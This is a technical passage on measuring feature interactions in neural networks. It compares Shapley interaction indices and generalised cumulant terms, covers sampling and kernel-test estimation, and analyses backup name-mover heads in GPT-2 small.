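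### Which value function is appropriate?

The table compares the two versions on all four functions at (1,1), with the Wick interactions from the previous section.

| Function | Interventional pair dividend | Conditional pair dividend | Wick interaction | Shapley value of each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.10 | 0.3 |
| OR | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.10 | 0.2 |
| XOR | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.20 | −0.1 |
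| Sum | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last row gives the main argument against the conditional version. The sum is additive, yet its conditional dividend is −0.6, the largest in magnitude in that column. Knowing that x is 1 raises the expected total from 1 to 1.8, partly because y is then probably 1 as well. Knowing that y is 1 has the same effect, so the two increases overlap, and the pair's dividend subtracts the overlap. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) gives the continuous counterpart. If the inputs are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the function β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ has an interaction term of −β₂ρx₁ − β₁ρx₂.

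The conditional version can also assign a nonzero value to an input that the model doesn't use. If the model just outputs x, the conditional Shapley value of y at (1,1) is 0.15, because knowing y helps predict x, while the interventional value is 0.

The interventional version, however, evaluates the model on combinations of inputs that may never occur, where its behaviour may mean little. If we want to know how informative the inputs are about the output, y does deserve some credit. But when dependence is strong, this credit can outweigh all other effects. Fumagalli and colleagues simulated four normal inputs, one of which had no effect on the outcome. When every pair had a correlation of 0.9, all four inputs had about equally high pure effects in the conditional version. Their full effects were small because the other three inputs could stand in for any one of them.

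The conditional version is useless for routes through a network because the routes carry copies of the same input, so v(S) equals the actual output for every non-empty S. With two copies, the pair's dividend is the mean output minus the actual output, whatever the network computes from the copies. Suppose it computes the AND of two copies of a bit that is 1 in 20% of examples. When the bit is 1, the conditional pair dividend is −0.8 and the interventional one is +0.8. The Shapley value of each copy is 0.4 in both versions.

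A value function can also describe a whole dataset. Owen and Prieur take v(S) to be the predictive power of the inputs in S, so the pair's dividend is the cooperative impact defined by König and colleagues. For AND in the two-word example, the dividend is −0.08 and each word has a Shapley value of 0.12. These Shapley values are never negative, because an extra input never makes the best prediction worse. Owen and Prieur see this as an advantage over importance scores based on functional ANOVA for dependent inputs, which can be negative. Their scores can also be used when the inputs are correlated normal variables or when some combinations never occur, either of which can make the ANOVA approach unusable.

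### Averaging over the data

The interventional dividend of a pair is

f(x,y) − E[f(x,Y)] − E[f(X,y)] + E_f(X,Y).

If we average this over the data, the first term becomes the joint expectation. The second and third each become the product expectation, because the fixed input and the drawn one come from separate examples. The last term is already the joint expectation. The average is therefore

2E_f(X,Y) − 2E_f(X|Y) = 2K_f(X,Y).

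For AND, the dividend is 0.4 when the words match and −0.1 when they differ. Its average is 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.30, which is twice the generalised covariance of 0.15. Subtracting the average from the dividend gives the generalised Wick interactions, which are 0.10 for matching words and −0.40 for mismatched ones. The same subtraction gives the generalised Wick interactions for every function of two inputs.

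The dividend of x alone, E[f(x,Y)] − E_f(X,Y), averages to −K_f, and so does the dividend of y. The three averages add up to zero because the dividends of all the non-empty sets add up to the output minus its mean. The Shapley value of x includes half the pair's dividend, so it averages to −K_f + 2K_f/2 = 0. Averaging interventional Shapley values over a dataset therefore removes the generalised covariance completely.

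An input's average Shapley value is zero for any number of inputs. Averaged over the data, v(S) is the expected output when we draw the inputs in S from one example and the rest from another, so it is the same for S and its complement. If we reveal the inputs in the reverse order, the inputs that came before i come after it, so the average change when we reveal i has the same size but the opposite sign. Every order is as likely as its reverse, so these changes average to zero.

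Conditional dividends are even less informative when averaged over the data, because the average is zero for every non-empty set. E[f given the inputs in T] averages to E[f] for every T, and the dividend adds and subtracts equally many of these expectations. For AND, the conditional pair dividend is −0.2 at (1,1), −0.4 for mismatched words and +0.4 at (0,0). Weighted by their probabilities, these values sum to −0.08 − 0.08 + 0.16 = 0. Despite its zero average, the dividend is not a pure interaction, because it averages −0.24 given that X is 1. Ferrere and colleagues note that a zero average does not guarantee a pure interaction when inputs are dependent.

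A generalised covariance can be non-zero only if the model is non-additive and the inputs are dependent. An interventional pair dividend requires only non-additivity, while a conditional pair dividend can be non-zero with either property alone.

The Wick terms are the dividends of a value function. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that this is true of any decomposition in which each term depends only on the inputs in its own set. The value of a set S is the sum of the terms for all its subsets. For two inputs, this gives the interventional value function, with K_f added when we know exactly one input. For AND at (1,1), v(x) is 0.65, between the interventional 0.5 and the conditional 0.8. Adding K_f changes v(x) and v(y) by the same amount, so the Shapley values stay the same.

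### Why the terms part ways at three inputs

With three inputs, subtracting an average no longer turns an interventional dividend into a Wick term. For the pair x and y, both calculations start from g(x,y) = E[f(x,y,Z)], the average output when we know x and y. Both also need the average output when we know only x. With the interventional value function, Y and Z come from the same example. The recursion of MacLeod and colleagues averages over Z before it averages over Y, so Y and Z come from separate examples.

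The gap between these two averages is the generalised covariance of Y and Z with x held fixed, which can vary with x. For example, if f = xyz, the gap is x·Cov[Y,Z]. With three inputs, the difference between the dividend and the Wick term can therefore vary with the input values, whereas with two inputs it was always 2K_f.

The table shows AND at (1,1,1) in the earlier example of three words from one sentence, where any two words agree 60% of the time.

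| Term | Wick term | Interventional dividend | Conditional dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Each input | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Each pair | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| All three | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 |

Each column accounts for the output of 1 and gives every word a Shapley value of about 0.27, but the share assigned to all three words together is 0.05, 0.20 or 0, depending on the column. The first two columns agree on the pairs only by coincidence, since over the whole dataset the Wick term for a pair averages 0 and the interventional dividend averages 0.05.

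Averaging the interventional dividends no longer isolates the corresponding cumulant terms either. By the refinement theorem, the dividend of x and y averages to

2K_f(X,Y|Z) + K_f(X,Y,Z).

The dividend of all three inputs averages to zero for every model, because for each set and its complement the formula adds one value and subtracts the other, and the two values have the same average. Suppose, for example, that Z is X XOR Y and f is AND. Then K_f(X,Y,Z) is −1/8 and the pairwise terms are zero, but each pair's dividend averages −1/8 and the triple's averages 0. Someone who looked at these averages would attribute a purely three-way dependence to the pairs.

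We cannot fix this by combining the averages differently, because K_f(X,Y,Z) includes the product expectation. The interventional value function never produces that term because it always draws the missing inputs jointly.

### Reporting only single inputs and pairs

A model with 20 inputs has more than a million dividends, so researchers usually report scores only for single inputs and pairs. An interaction index is a rule for handling the dividends of larger sets. To compare four indices, suppose that three inputs have a joint dividend m and all other dividends are zero.

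The Shapley interaction index starts from the contrast between two inputs i and j when we also know a set T of other inputs, v(T,i,j) − v(T,i) − v(T,j) + v(T). It averages this contrast over random orders in which i and j count as one player and T is the set of inputs before them. Here the contrast is m if T contains the third input and 0 otherwise. The third input comes before the pair in half of the orders, so each pair's score is m/2.

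*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) introduces the Shapley–Taylor index, which keeps i and j as separate players. Here T is the set of inputs that come before both i and j in an ordering. The third input comes first in a third of the orderings, so each pair's score is m/3. Each single input's score is just its own dividend, which is zero.

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) approximates v(S) by the sum of the scores of the single inputs and pairs inside S. The approximation must be exact when S is empty and when it contains every input. For the other sets, the scores minimise a weighted sum of squared errors, and with three inputs all the weights are equal. If each input has score a and each pair has score b, then 3a + 3b must equal m for the full set. The scores sum to a for every one-input set and to 2a + b for every two-input set,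 while v is 0 for all of them. The error is smallest at a = −m/6 and b = m/2.

The fourth index, the n-Shapley values of Bordt and von Luxburg, uses the Shapley interaction index for pairs and corrects the scores of single inputs for double counting. At order 2, it subtracts half of each pair's score from the Shapley values of both members. Each input here has a Shapley value of m/3 and belongs to two pairs, so its corrected score is m/3 − m/4 − m/4 = −m/6.

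| Index | Three-input dividend m: each pair | Each input | Four-input dividend m: each pair | Each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | m/2 | m/3 | m/3 | m/4 |
| Shapley–Taylor | m/3 | 0 | m/6 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | m/2 | −m/6 | 3m/10 | −m/5 |
| n-Shapley values | m/2 | −m/6 | m/3 | −m/4 |

The single-input entries of the Shapley interaction index are ordinary Shapley values. The index's scores add up to 2.5m in the first case and 3m in the second, while the scores of the other three indices always add up to m. Faith-Shap and the n-Shapley values agree for three inputs but differ at four.

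Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if every dividend involving more than two inputs is zero, the Shapley–Taylor, Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values all equal the dividends, because there are no higher-order dividends to redistribute. For the conditional value function, however, this guarantee requires independent inputs, because dependence can create large dividends even for an additive model. In their experiments, higher-order interaction varied widely between classifiers. It was very high for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a case by its most similar training examples, although these classifiers tended to be less accurate than an additive model.

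### The axioms behind the indices

Four conditions determine the Shapley value uniquely, and all of them have natural extensions to pairs:

- Linearity: if we add two value functions, their scores add.
- Symmetry: inputs that play the same role have the same scores.
- Dummy: an input that never changes v has a score of zero, alone and in every pair.
- Efficiency: all the scores together add up to the output minus its mean.

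For pairs, these conditions leave many possible indices. Each proposal therefore adds something or gives something up.

The Shapley interaction index satisfies a recursive axiom instead of efficiency. Under this axiom, the score of i and j equals the score of i when j is always present minus its score when j is always absent. This matches the everyday idea that two inputs interact if one changes the effect of the other. It also makes a pair's score independent of how many interaction orders we report.

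Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the index inflates interactions. In their example, the model is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃ with all three inputs present, and they expect a main effect of 1 for each input and a total interaction of c. The pair scores instead add up to 3c/2. The n-Shapley values correct the single-input scores for this, which leaves each input with a main effect of 1 − c/6, a negative number if c is above 6. (The paper gives 1 − c/3, which is an arithmetic error.) Faith-Shap gives the same main effects, so the objection also applies to it.

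Shapley–Taylor keeps all four conditions and adds an interaction distribution axiom. Under this axiom, if the only non-zero dividend belongs to a set T, a smaller subset of T must score zero unless it has the largest size we report. At order 2, a larger interaction can therefore affect the scores of pairs but not those of single inputs. In the example, each input has a main effect of exactly 1 and each pair scores c/3.

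Tsai and colleagues reply that this makes single-input scores depend on the unrepresentative case where every other input is missing. In their example, 11 people share a task that needs at least two. A group of n ≥ 2 people produces n, minus p for every pair, because some pairs do not cooperate. One would expect individual scores near 1 and pair scores near −p. With p = 0.1, Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091. Shapley–Taylor gives every person 0, because nobody can do the task alone, and efficiency then forces a positive score of 0.1 on every pair. With p = 0.2, the full group produces nothing, so all the Shapley–Taylor scores are zero.

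Faith-Shap requires the scores to approximate v across all sets, rather than adding a further axiom about how to divide interactions. Tsai and colleagues prove that only one index of this kind meets the four conditions. For the three-input dividend m, Faith-Shap's squared error over the six intermediate sets is m²/6, half that of Shapley–Taylor. The drawback is that a single input's score is a fitted coefficient, so it can be negative even when the input has no effect by itself and only a positive effect in combination.

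The n-Shapley values have a different justification, which is that they let a researcher gradually separate interactions from the single-input scores. They equal the Shapley values at order 1 and approach the full set of dividends as the order rises.

The indices can give very different scores for the majority function of three inputs, which is 1 if at least two are present. Each pair has a dividend of 1 and the triple has −2. Shapley–Taylor gives each pair 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 and each input 0, so the output looks like pure interaction. Faith-Shap gives each pair 1 − 1 = 0 and each input 1/3, so the output looks additive. The Shapley interaction index also gives each pair 0. This is a correct average, because the contrast between two inputs is +1 when the third is absent and −1 when it is present, though Dhamdhere and colleagues consider the zero a serious flaw. The pair scores alone don't show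 that the contrast changes sign, so we also need the dividend of the triple.

### Work that unifies the scores

The comparison above relies on every index being a weighted sum of dividends. Since 2024, several papers have used this fact to classify attribution methods in general. Fumagalli and colleagues sort local scores by the value function, by whether they describe single inputs, groups or interactions, and by how much weight they give to dividends of larger sets. Their framework also covers scores for whole datasets. If v is the variance of the best prediction and the inputs are independent, each dividend is the variance of one functional ANOVA component. With dependent inputs, the dividends also include covariances between components, so a negative dividend has no simple meaning.

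*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) extends the result to nearly any method that works by removing inputs, including many designed without game theory in mind. Three choices define such a method: which behaviour of the model to explain, how to decompose the function additively, and which weights to use when combining the parts. The generalised Wick decomposition would be one option for the second choice. Gevaert and Saeys also observe that methods can satisfy the same axioms and still contradict each other in practice. As the AND example shows, this can happen because the axioms constrain the weights but not the value function, and the sign of the interaction depends on the value function.

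*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, presents Shapley–Taylor as the extension of Shapley values to groups of inputs. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) show in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* that at order 2, under Shapley–Taylor, Faith-Shap and the n-Shapley values alike, an input's Shapley value equals its own score plus half the score of every pair that includes it. For example, a three-input dividend m contributes 0 + m/6 + m/6 = m/3 to each of its inputs' Shapley values under Shapley–Taylor, and −m/6 + m/4 + m/4 = m/3 under the other two. The indices therefore give each input the same total but assign different amounts of it to interactions.

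Baniecki and colleagues also split interactions by direction. They take the attribution of one input as the value to explain, and compute Shapley values for the other inputs' influence on it. If the original attribution is a Shapley value, the two directions are equal and add up to the Shapley–Taylor score. With other attribution methods, the two directions can differ. For example, one simple method multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it. For the function x₁ + x₁x₂², the influence of x₂ on the attribution of x₁ is then x₁x₂², and the influence of x₁ on the attribution of x₂ is twice as large, because differentiating the square introduces a factor of 2.

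## How are the terms estimated from data, and at what cost?

For two inputs, we estimate K_f(X,Y) by resampling. We average the model's output over real rows of the dataset, average it again over inputs that take x and y from different random rows, and subtract the second average from the first.

Both averages have a random error, whose typical size is the standard error. The output of AND on the two-word data has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for real pairs and 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 for separate draws. With 1,000 draws of each kind, the standard error of the difference is √((0.24 + 0.1875)/1,000), or about 0.021. The true value of 0.15 is about seven times as large, so it is easy to detect, but a term of 0.02 would be hard to tell from zero. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

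### Reusing the same rows

We can reduce the error without extra computation by using the same 1,000 rows for both averages. We shuffle the rows, then pair each x with the y from the next row, and the last x with the first y. Every value of x and y then occurs equally often in the two averages, so any additive part of the output cancels exactly. For the sum x + y, the estimate is zero in every sample, whereas fresh draws would give a standard error of 0.036. For AND, the standard error falls from 0.021 to 0.010.

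We can also pair each x with the y from two rows down, three rows down and so on, until we have used all 999,000 mismatched pairs.

| Estimate for AND | Model runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh draws for each average | 2,000 | 0.021 |
| Same 1,000 rows, one mismatched partner each | 2,000 | 0.010 |
| Same rows, ten partners each | 11,000 | 0.0068 |
| Same rows, all mismatched pairs | 1,000,000 | 0.0063 |

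Almost all the benefit comes from the first few partners. With all pairs in use, the standard error is approximately the standard deviation of the generalised Wick interaction divided by the square root of the number of rows, here 0.2/√1,000. This is because each row affects the estimate through its own output minus the average outputs for its x and for its y, which equals the Wick interaction up to a constant. Reducing the error further requires more rows.

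The mismatched average should leave out pairs in which x and y come from the same row. Including them multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/n on average, where n is the number of rows. The resulting underestimate is negligible for 1,000 rows but is 10% for ten.

### Three or more inputs

With more inputs, we sample each partition in the same way, using a separate random row for each block. Once we have an average for every partition, we don't need to run the model again, because each K_f is a fixed combination of these averages.

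MacLeod and colleagues published Python code that computes the combinations from their recursive definition. These combinations form the rows of a change-of-basis matrix, which converts a list of expectations into a list of terms.

The matrix arithmetic takes little computation, but the number of expectations grows very quickly. The table compares the number of partitions with the number of subsets, which is the number of values needed for a full set of dividends. The last column shows how much larger the standard error is for the term for all the inputs together than for a single expectation, assuming that we sample each partition independently and that the output has the same variance under all of them.

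| Inputs | Partitions | Subsets | Error of the all-input term, relative to one expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 15 | 16 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 52 | 32 | 32 |
| 10 | 115,975 | 1,024 | about 480,000 |

For ten inputs, 1,000 runs per partition would take 116 million runs in total. The error is an even bigger obstacle. A partition with b blocks has a coefficient of (b−1)!, so with ten blocks the formula multiplies a small error in the product expectation by 362,880. By contrast, the same calculation gives the dividend of all ten inputs an error only 32 times that of a single value, because its coefficients are all 1 or −1. Reusing rows lowers the error of the cumulant term, but measuring a ten-way term by brute force is still unrealistic.

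Computing the generalised Wick terms at one particular set of input values requires still more averages, because we can hold any subset of the inputs fixed and partition the rest. Two inputs require five averages, counting the output itself, and ten inputs require 678,570.

The simplest way to avoid estimating every term is to measure only pairs. Ten inputs have 45 pairs. For each pair, we draw its two inputs together and the other eight separately, then subtract the product expectation, so we need 46 expectations. We should also measure the joint expectation, because subtracting the product expectation and the pair terms from it leaves the total of all the other terms. When Z is X XOR Y and the model is AND, this remainder is −1/8, so the pairs have missed something. A remainder of zero does not show that the other terms are all zero, because they can cancel.

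We can also group the inputs. If we sort ten words into three phrases and always draw the words of a phrase together, only five partitions remain. We can no longer measure interactions within a phrase, but we are often interested in larger units anyway. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, recommend the same step for language models, where the units can be words, phrases or sentences instead of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). They report that fewer than ten segments of a text are often enough to explain a prediction.

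The check that needs the least computation compares the fall in output from a joint ablation with the sum of the falls from single ablations. For ten components, we resample each one alone and then all ten together, which takes eleven averages. With two components, the gap (the joint fall minus the sum of the single falls) is the pair's interventional dividend with its sign reversed. For OR at (1,1), the gap is 0.4 − 0 = 0.4, so the dividend is −0.4. With more components, the sum of the single falls counts each set's dividend once for every member, while the joint fall counts it once. The gap therefore mixes all the interactions and gives the most weight to the largest sets. A large gap shows that single-component scores are misleading but doesn't identify which components are responsible.

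### Inputs that never occur

The objection to the interventional value function also applies here. Separate draws can create inputs that never occur in the data, and the model's outputs on them count fully towards the product expectation.

A model's generalised covariance can depend on its outputs for inputs that never occur in the data. Suppose two bits are each 1 half the time and always equal. AND, OR and a model that just copies x then give the same output on every real input, but their generalised covariances are +0.25, −0.25 and 0 because they differ on (0,1) and (1,0), which never occur. If three networks trained on these data ended up computing these three functions, nothing in the training would have favoured one over another, so the differences between their measured covariances would be accidental.

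How serious this is depends on the question. If new data might contain the mismatched pairs, we want to tell AND from OR. In path patching, the copies of an input are always equal in normal use, and we give them different values to find out which routes matter. But someone who wants to explain a model's average output on its usual data can reasonably object that a large part of the explanation comes from inputs outside that data.

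Masking has the same problem, since a sentence full of mask symbols is no more natural than a spliced one. Zhang and colleagues rely on a theorem that a network has few important interactions if, among other conditions, its confidence does not drop too steeply as more of the input is masked. They defend this condition by pointing out that real applications often involve partly hidden objects. That is reasonable for images but less obvious for text, where deleting a single "not" can reverse the meaning.

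With two inputs, we can't solve this problem by drawing each replacement from examples that fit the rest of the input. If we draw x and then draw y from the rows that have this value of x, we are sampling from the joint distribution again, so the difference between the two averages is zero for every model.

A milder version draws x and y separately from rows that share some third property. Suppose half the sentences in the two-word example are French, and each word independently belongs to its sentence's language about 89% of the time. The two words then agree 80% of the time, as before. If we draw x and y from different sentences in the same language, mismatched pairs are no more common than in the data. But given the language, the words are independent, so the difference is now zero for every model, while the original K_f for AND is 0.15. The original measures everything that the words'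 co-occurrence contributes to the average output, and the new difference measures only what remains after accounting for language.

Conditional sampling is also harder to do, because with many inputs, few rows match all the values we want to hold fixed. We therefore need a second model to generate plausible replacements, and its errors become part of the measurement.

### Kernel tests

K_f is zero for every model if the inputs are independent, so it makes sense to test the data for independence before running the model. Kernel tests can do this using only the data.

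A kernel is a function that measures how similar two values are, for example 1 if they are equal and close to 0 if they are far apart. It defines a family of functions, each with a norm, a number that is higher for functions that are larger or change more abruptly. The functions with a norm of at most 1 form the unit ball. If the largest generalised covariance that any function in the unit ball has on the data is small, then no smooth function of moderate size can have a large K_f.

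We can find this maximum without searching. As Sejdinovic and colleagues explain, any difference between two distributions has a representative in the family, and the average of f against that difference is the inner product of f with the representative. K_f is the average of f against the difference between the joint distribution and the product of the marginals. Over the unit ball, the inner product is largest when f has norm 1 and points in the same direction as the representative, and it then equals the representative's norm. The square of this norm is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a widely used measure of dependence, so the largest K_f is √HSIC.

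For the two-word example, we can use a kernel that is 1 if two pairs of words are identical and 0 otherwise. The squared norm of a function is then the sum of its four squared values. The joint and product probabilities differ by 0.15 in each of the four cells, so HSIC is 4 × 0.15² = 0.09. Its square root, 0.30, is the largest K_f that a function of norm 1 can have. The function that reaches this maximum is ½ for matching words and −½ for mismatched ones. AND also has a norm of 1, but its K_f is 0.15, half the maximum.

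For other functions in the family, the bound is the norm of f times √HSIC. A neural network may have a very large norm, or may not belong to the family at all, so a small HSIC does not guarantee a small K_f. An HSIC of exactly zero does guarantee a small K_f with a suitable kernel, such as a Gaussian, because HSIC is then zero only if the inputs are independent.

To estimate HSIC from n rows, we make one table of the similarity between every pair of rows in x and another for y. We adjust each table so that every row and column averages zero, multiply the tables entry by entry, and average the products. The result is positive if rows that are similar in x also tend to be similar in y. This estimate has a bias of order 1/n, and Sejdinovic and colleagues refer to an unbiased version. To test significance, we shuffle the y values many times and count how often the shuffled data give a value at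 least as large as the original.

Sejdinovic and colleagues built a test for three variables by multiplying three adjusted tables instead of two. Liu and colleagues used Streitberg's measure to extend the approach to any number of variables. Adjusting the tables removes every partition in which some variable is alone, which reduces the number of terms from 52 to 11 for five variables and from 4,140 to 715 for eight. Liu and colleagues' test checks whether the variables can be split into independent groups. Five variables can be divided into two groups in 15 ways. For each division, the test shuffles one group against the other, and it reports a five-way interaction only if it rejects independence for all 15.

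The validation used artificial data with five variables and 80 samples. Both Lancaster's measure and Streitberg's detected when one variable was independent of the other four, but only Streitberg's detected when a group of two was independent of a group of three. In another experiment, the fifth variable was the sum of the other four modulo 4 in a growing share of the samples, so that no smaller set of variables showed any dependence. Both measures reliably rejected complete independence once the share was high. An established test designed to detect departures from complete independence needed about 1,000 samples to perform comparably.

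Computing time rises steeply with the number of variables. Liu and colleagues also tested brain scans from 50 people, using up to 500 sets of regions from each of several brain networks. For one network, on a 2015 desktop computer, the tests took 12 seconds for sets of three regions, under six minutes for sets of four and 2 hours 18 minutes for sets of five.

A significant result says nothing about the model, which may still be additive. It only means that measuring K_f is worthwhile.

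### Finding a few large interactions

The dividends at a single input pose a different problem because there are so many of them. A text of 100 words has more than 75 million sets of five words, and we cannot run the model for each. But if only a few sets matter, we may be able to find them without checking the rest.

Some evidence suggests that few interactions matter. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, ran language models on every masked version of short multiple-choice questions. The strongest 3% to 5% of interactions closely reproduced the outputs. Zhang and colleagues report that an input typically has 50 to 150 interactions, which took 30 to 50 seconds to compute. Both groups divide the output into parts explained by AND-like and OR-like interactions. Zhang and colleagues describe choosing the division that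 minimizes the total size of the interactions, so some of the sparsity comes from how the output is divided.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) exploits sparsity to handle about 1,000 inputs, whereas earlier methods for interactions handled at most about 20. It estimates Fourier coefficients rather than estimating dividends directly. The Fourier coefficient of a set is half the difference between two average outputs, one over all the maskings that hide an even number of the set's members and one over those that hide an odd number. Averaging reduces independent errors in the outputs. In contrast, the dividend of five inputs adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so these errors grow by a factor of √32, or nearly six.

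The method works like decoding a message sent over a noisy line:

1. SPEX chooses groups of maskings for which the coefficients add up in batches. Since few coefficients are large, many batches contain only one large coefficient.
2. It repeats each group with certain inputs switched between masked and visible. A switch reverses the sign of a coefficient if it affects an odd number of inputs in that coefficient's set.
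3. The pattern of reversals identifies the set. The switches follow an error-correcting code, so the method can tolerate some wrong signs.
4. SPEX uses each coefficient it has found to help separate the remaining batches, and repeats the process.

If the other settings stay the same, the number of model runs grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, so going from 100 inputs to 1,000 increases it by 50%. However, even 100 inputs already require about 20,000 runs.

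*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this about tenfold by using a second regularity. In a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, more than 80% of the sets formed by removing one input from a large interaction also had large coefficients. Decision trees learn such hierarchies well because they add one input after another. ProxySPEX therefore runs the language model on random maskings, trains an ensemble of trees to predict the outputs, and computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients matched the accuracy of the full ensemble. On four datasets, the results predicted the model's outputs for new maskings about 15% to 25% better than scores for single inputs did.

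The hierarchy is also a weakness. XOR has a coefficient for the pair of inputs but none for either input alone, so a tree that chooses one input at a time has no basis for choosing the first one. A method that finds interactions through their smaller subsets is therefore likely to miss the cases where single-input scores fail most completely.

Reading off the trees' coefficients also gives the trees' interactions, which may differ from the model's. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which can correct for this by estimating the interactions in the part of the model's output that the trees failed to predict. ProxySHAP also computes the trees' interactions exactly, without the exponential growth in computation with tree depth that limits ProxySPEX. In tests on 54 datasets, it had lower error than ProxySPEX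 with few model runs and lower error than the best regression method with many.

However, the correction can make the estimates worse. For interactions of k inputs out of n, the bound on the correction's variance is proportional to n^(k−1) divided by the number of sampled maskings, so with 100 inputs, the number of maskings should be far above 100 for pairs and far above 10,000 for triples. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 inputs. They also acknowledge that many of their test models were tree ensembles, which may favour a method based on trees, although the method kept its advantage on other kinds of model.

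Estimating Shapley values requires only part of the value function. Any value function is the sum of a part that gives every set the same value as its complement and a part that changes sign between a set and its complement. As the previous section showed, the first part's Shapley values are all zero, so only the second part matters. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) fits that part alone and uses a proxy model to select which interactions to include, since 100 inputs have 161,700 sets of three.

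None of these methods estimates the generalised cumulant terms, because they use value functions, which cannot be used to compute the expectation for a partition such as X|Y|Z. For now, sampling is the only way to measure that expectation.

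## What have measurements of interactions found in neural networks?

The best-documented interaction inside a language model appears in a simple task. The model must complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than the repeated name "John". In 2023 Kevin Wang, Shlegeris and colleagues worked out which attention heads do this in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 heads that OpenAI released in 2019. Three heads, the primary name-movers, copy the correct name to the output. Eight others, the backup name-movers, do little of this in a normal run but much more when the primary ones are removed. Researchers call this compensation self-repair.

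### Removing primary and backup heads

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed heads singly and in groups by setting their outputs to zero, and measured the effect on the margin, which is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one. The intact model has a margin of 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of the falls when removed singly | Fall when removed together |
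|---|---|---|
| 3 primary name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name-movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together did almost twice as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. For a random set of eleven heads, the combined damage was about equal to the sum.

We can locate the interaction by treating each group as one component. Removing the backups causes a fall of 0.30 while the primary heads are in place, but 1.30 − 0.28 = 1.02 after the primary heads have been removed. The difference of 0.72 is the interaction between the groups. Within each group, the joint fall is slightly smaller than the sum of the individual falls, by 0.02 for the primary heads and 0.07 for the backups. These three terms account for the whole discrepancy in the last row, since 0.72 − 0.02 − 0.07 = 0.63. Someone who tested only the primary heads, even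 all three at once, would therefore have found no sign of the interaction with the backups.

In the intact model, the primary heads directly add 2.52 to the margin, the eight documented backups add 0.57, and the other 133 heads together subtract 0.77. When the primary heads are removed, the backups add 1.68 and the other heads add 0.39, and the margin falls by only 0.28 rather than 2.52. The backups supply 1.11 of this compensation, about half, and the other heads supply 1.17. Some of the other heads' share may come from copy suppression, in which a head pushes down a word that earlier heads have pushed up. With the primary heads gone, such a head has less to push down.

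Rescaling could also account for part of the compensation. GPT-2 rescales the running total of its components' outputs before later steps use it, so removing a large contribution gives the remaining ones more weight. When Gong and colleagues fixed the scaling at its normal values, the backup heads' effect still grew about 81% as much, so most of the growth comes from how the heads themselves respond to the removal.

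This response is gradual. Removing a single backup lowers the margin by 0.047 on average when the primary heads are at full strength, 0.076 when they are at half strength and 0.104 when they are off. To test whether the response matters, the researchers removed the primary heads and then held the backups at their outputs from a normal run. The margin fell by a further 0.57. The backups were still present, so the further drop came from preventing their response.

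### Is this a large generalised covariance?

MacLeod and colleagues had already cited the backup heads as evidence that interactions occur in practice. In a footnote to their post, they write that Wang and colleagues computed something like

E[E_Y(f − E_X f) − (f − E_X f)]

and found that it was large. Here X is the input to the name-movers, Y is the input to the backups, and E_X and E_Y are averages over resampled values. The quantity f − E_X f is the fall in output when we resample the name-movers. The expression therefore compares that fall with the backups resampled to the same fall with the backups intact.

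The footnote gives this expression as K_f(X,Y), but by the post's definitions it is −K_f(X,Y). Averaged over the data, f − E_X f is the joint expectation minus the product expectation, which is K_f. The other part averages to zero because X is unrelated to Y once Y comes from another example, so resampling X makes no difference on average. Subtracting K_f from zero gives −K_f. The interaction is as large as in the footnote, but the generalised covariance is negative, as it was for OR in the two-word example.

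There is a further complication, because the margin also depends on which name is correct. If the name-movers and backups both receive values from other prompts, we still score the output against the original prompt's answer. The correct name, Z, is therefore a third input. With separate draws for the replacements, the expression becomes

E_f(X,Z|Y) − E_f(X|Y|Z) − E_f(X,Y,Z) + E_f(Y,Z|X).

Substituting the refinement theorem gives

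−[K_f(X,Y|Z) + K_f(X,Y,Z)].

A simplified model shows which of these terms matters. Suppose the output is 1 if at least one of the two groups carries the correct name and 0 otherwise, and that there are so many names that two prompts almost never share one. The output is then 1 under X,Y,Z, under X,Z|Y and under Y,Z|X, because at least one group comes from the original prompt. It is approximately 0 under X,Y|Z and X|Y|Z. The pairwise term K_f(X,Y|Z) is therefore about 0, while K_f(X,Y,Z) is 1 − 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. In this model, the redundancy between primary and backup heads appears only in a three-way term that includes the correct answer, so measuring the generalised covariance of the two groups after averaging over the correct answer would miss it.

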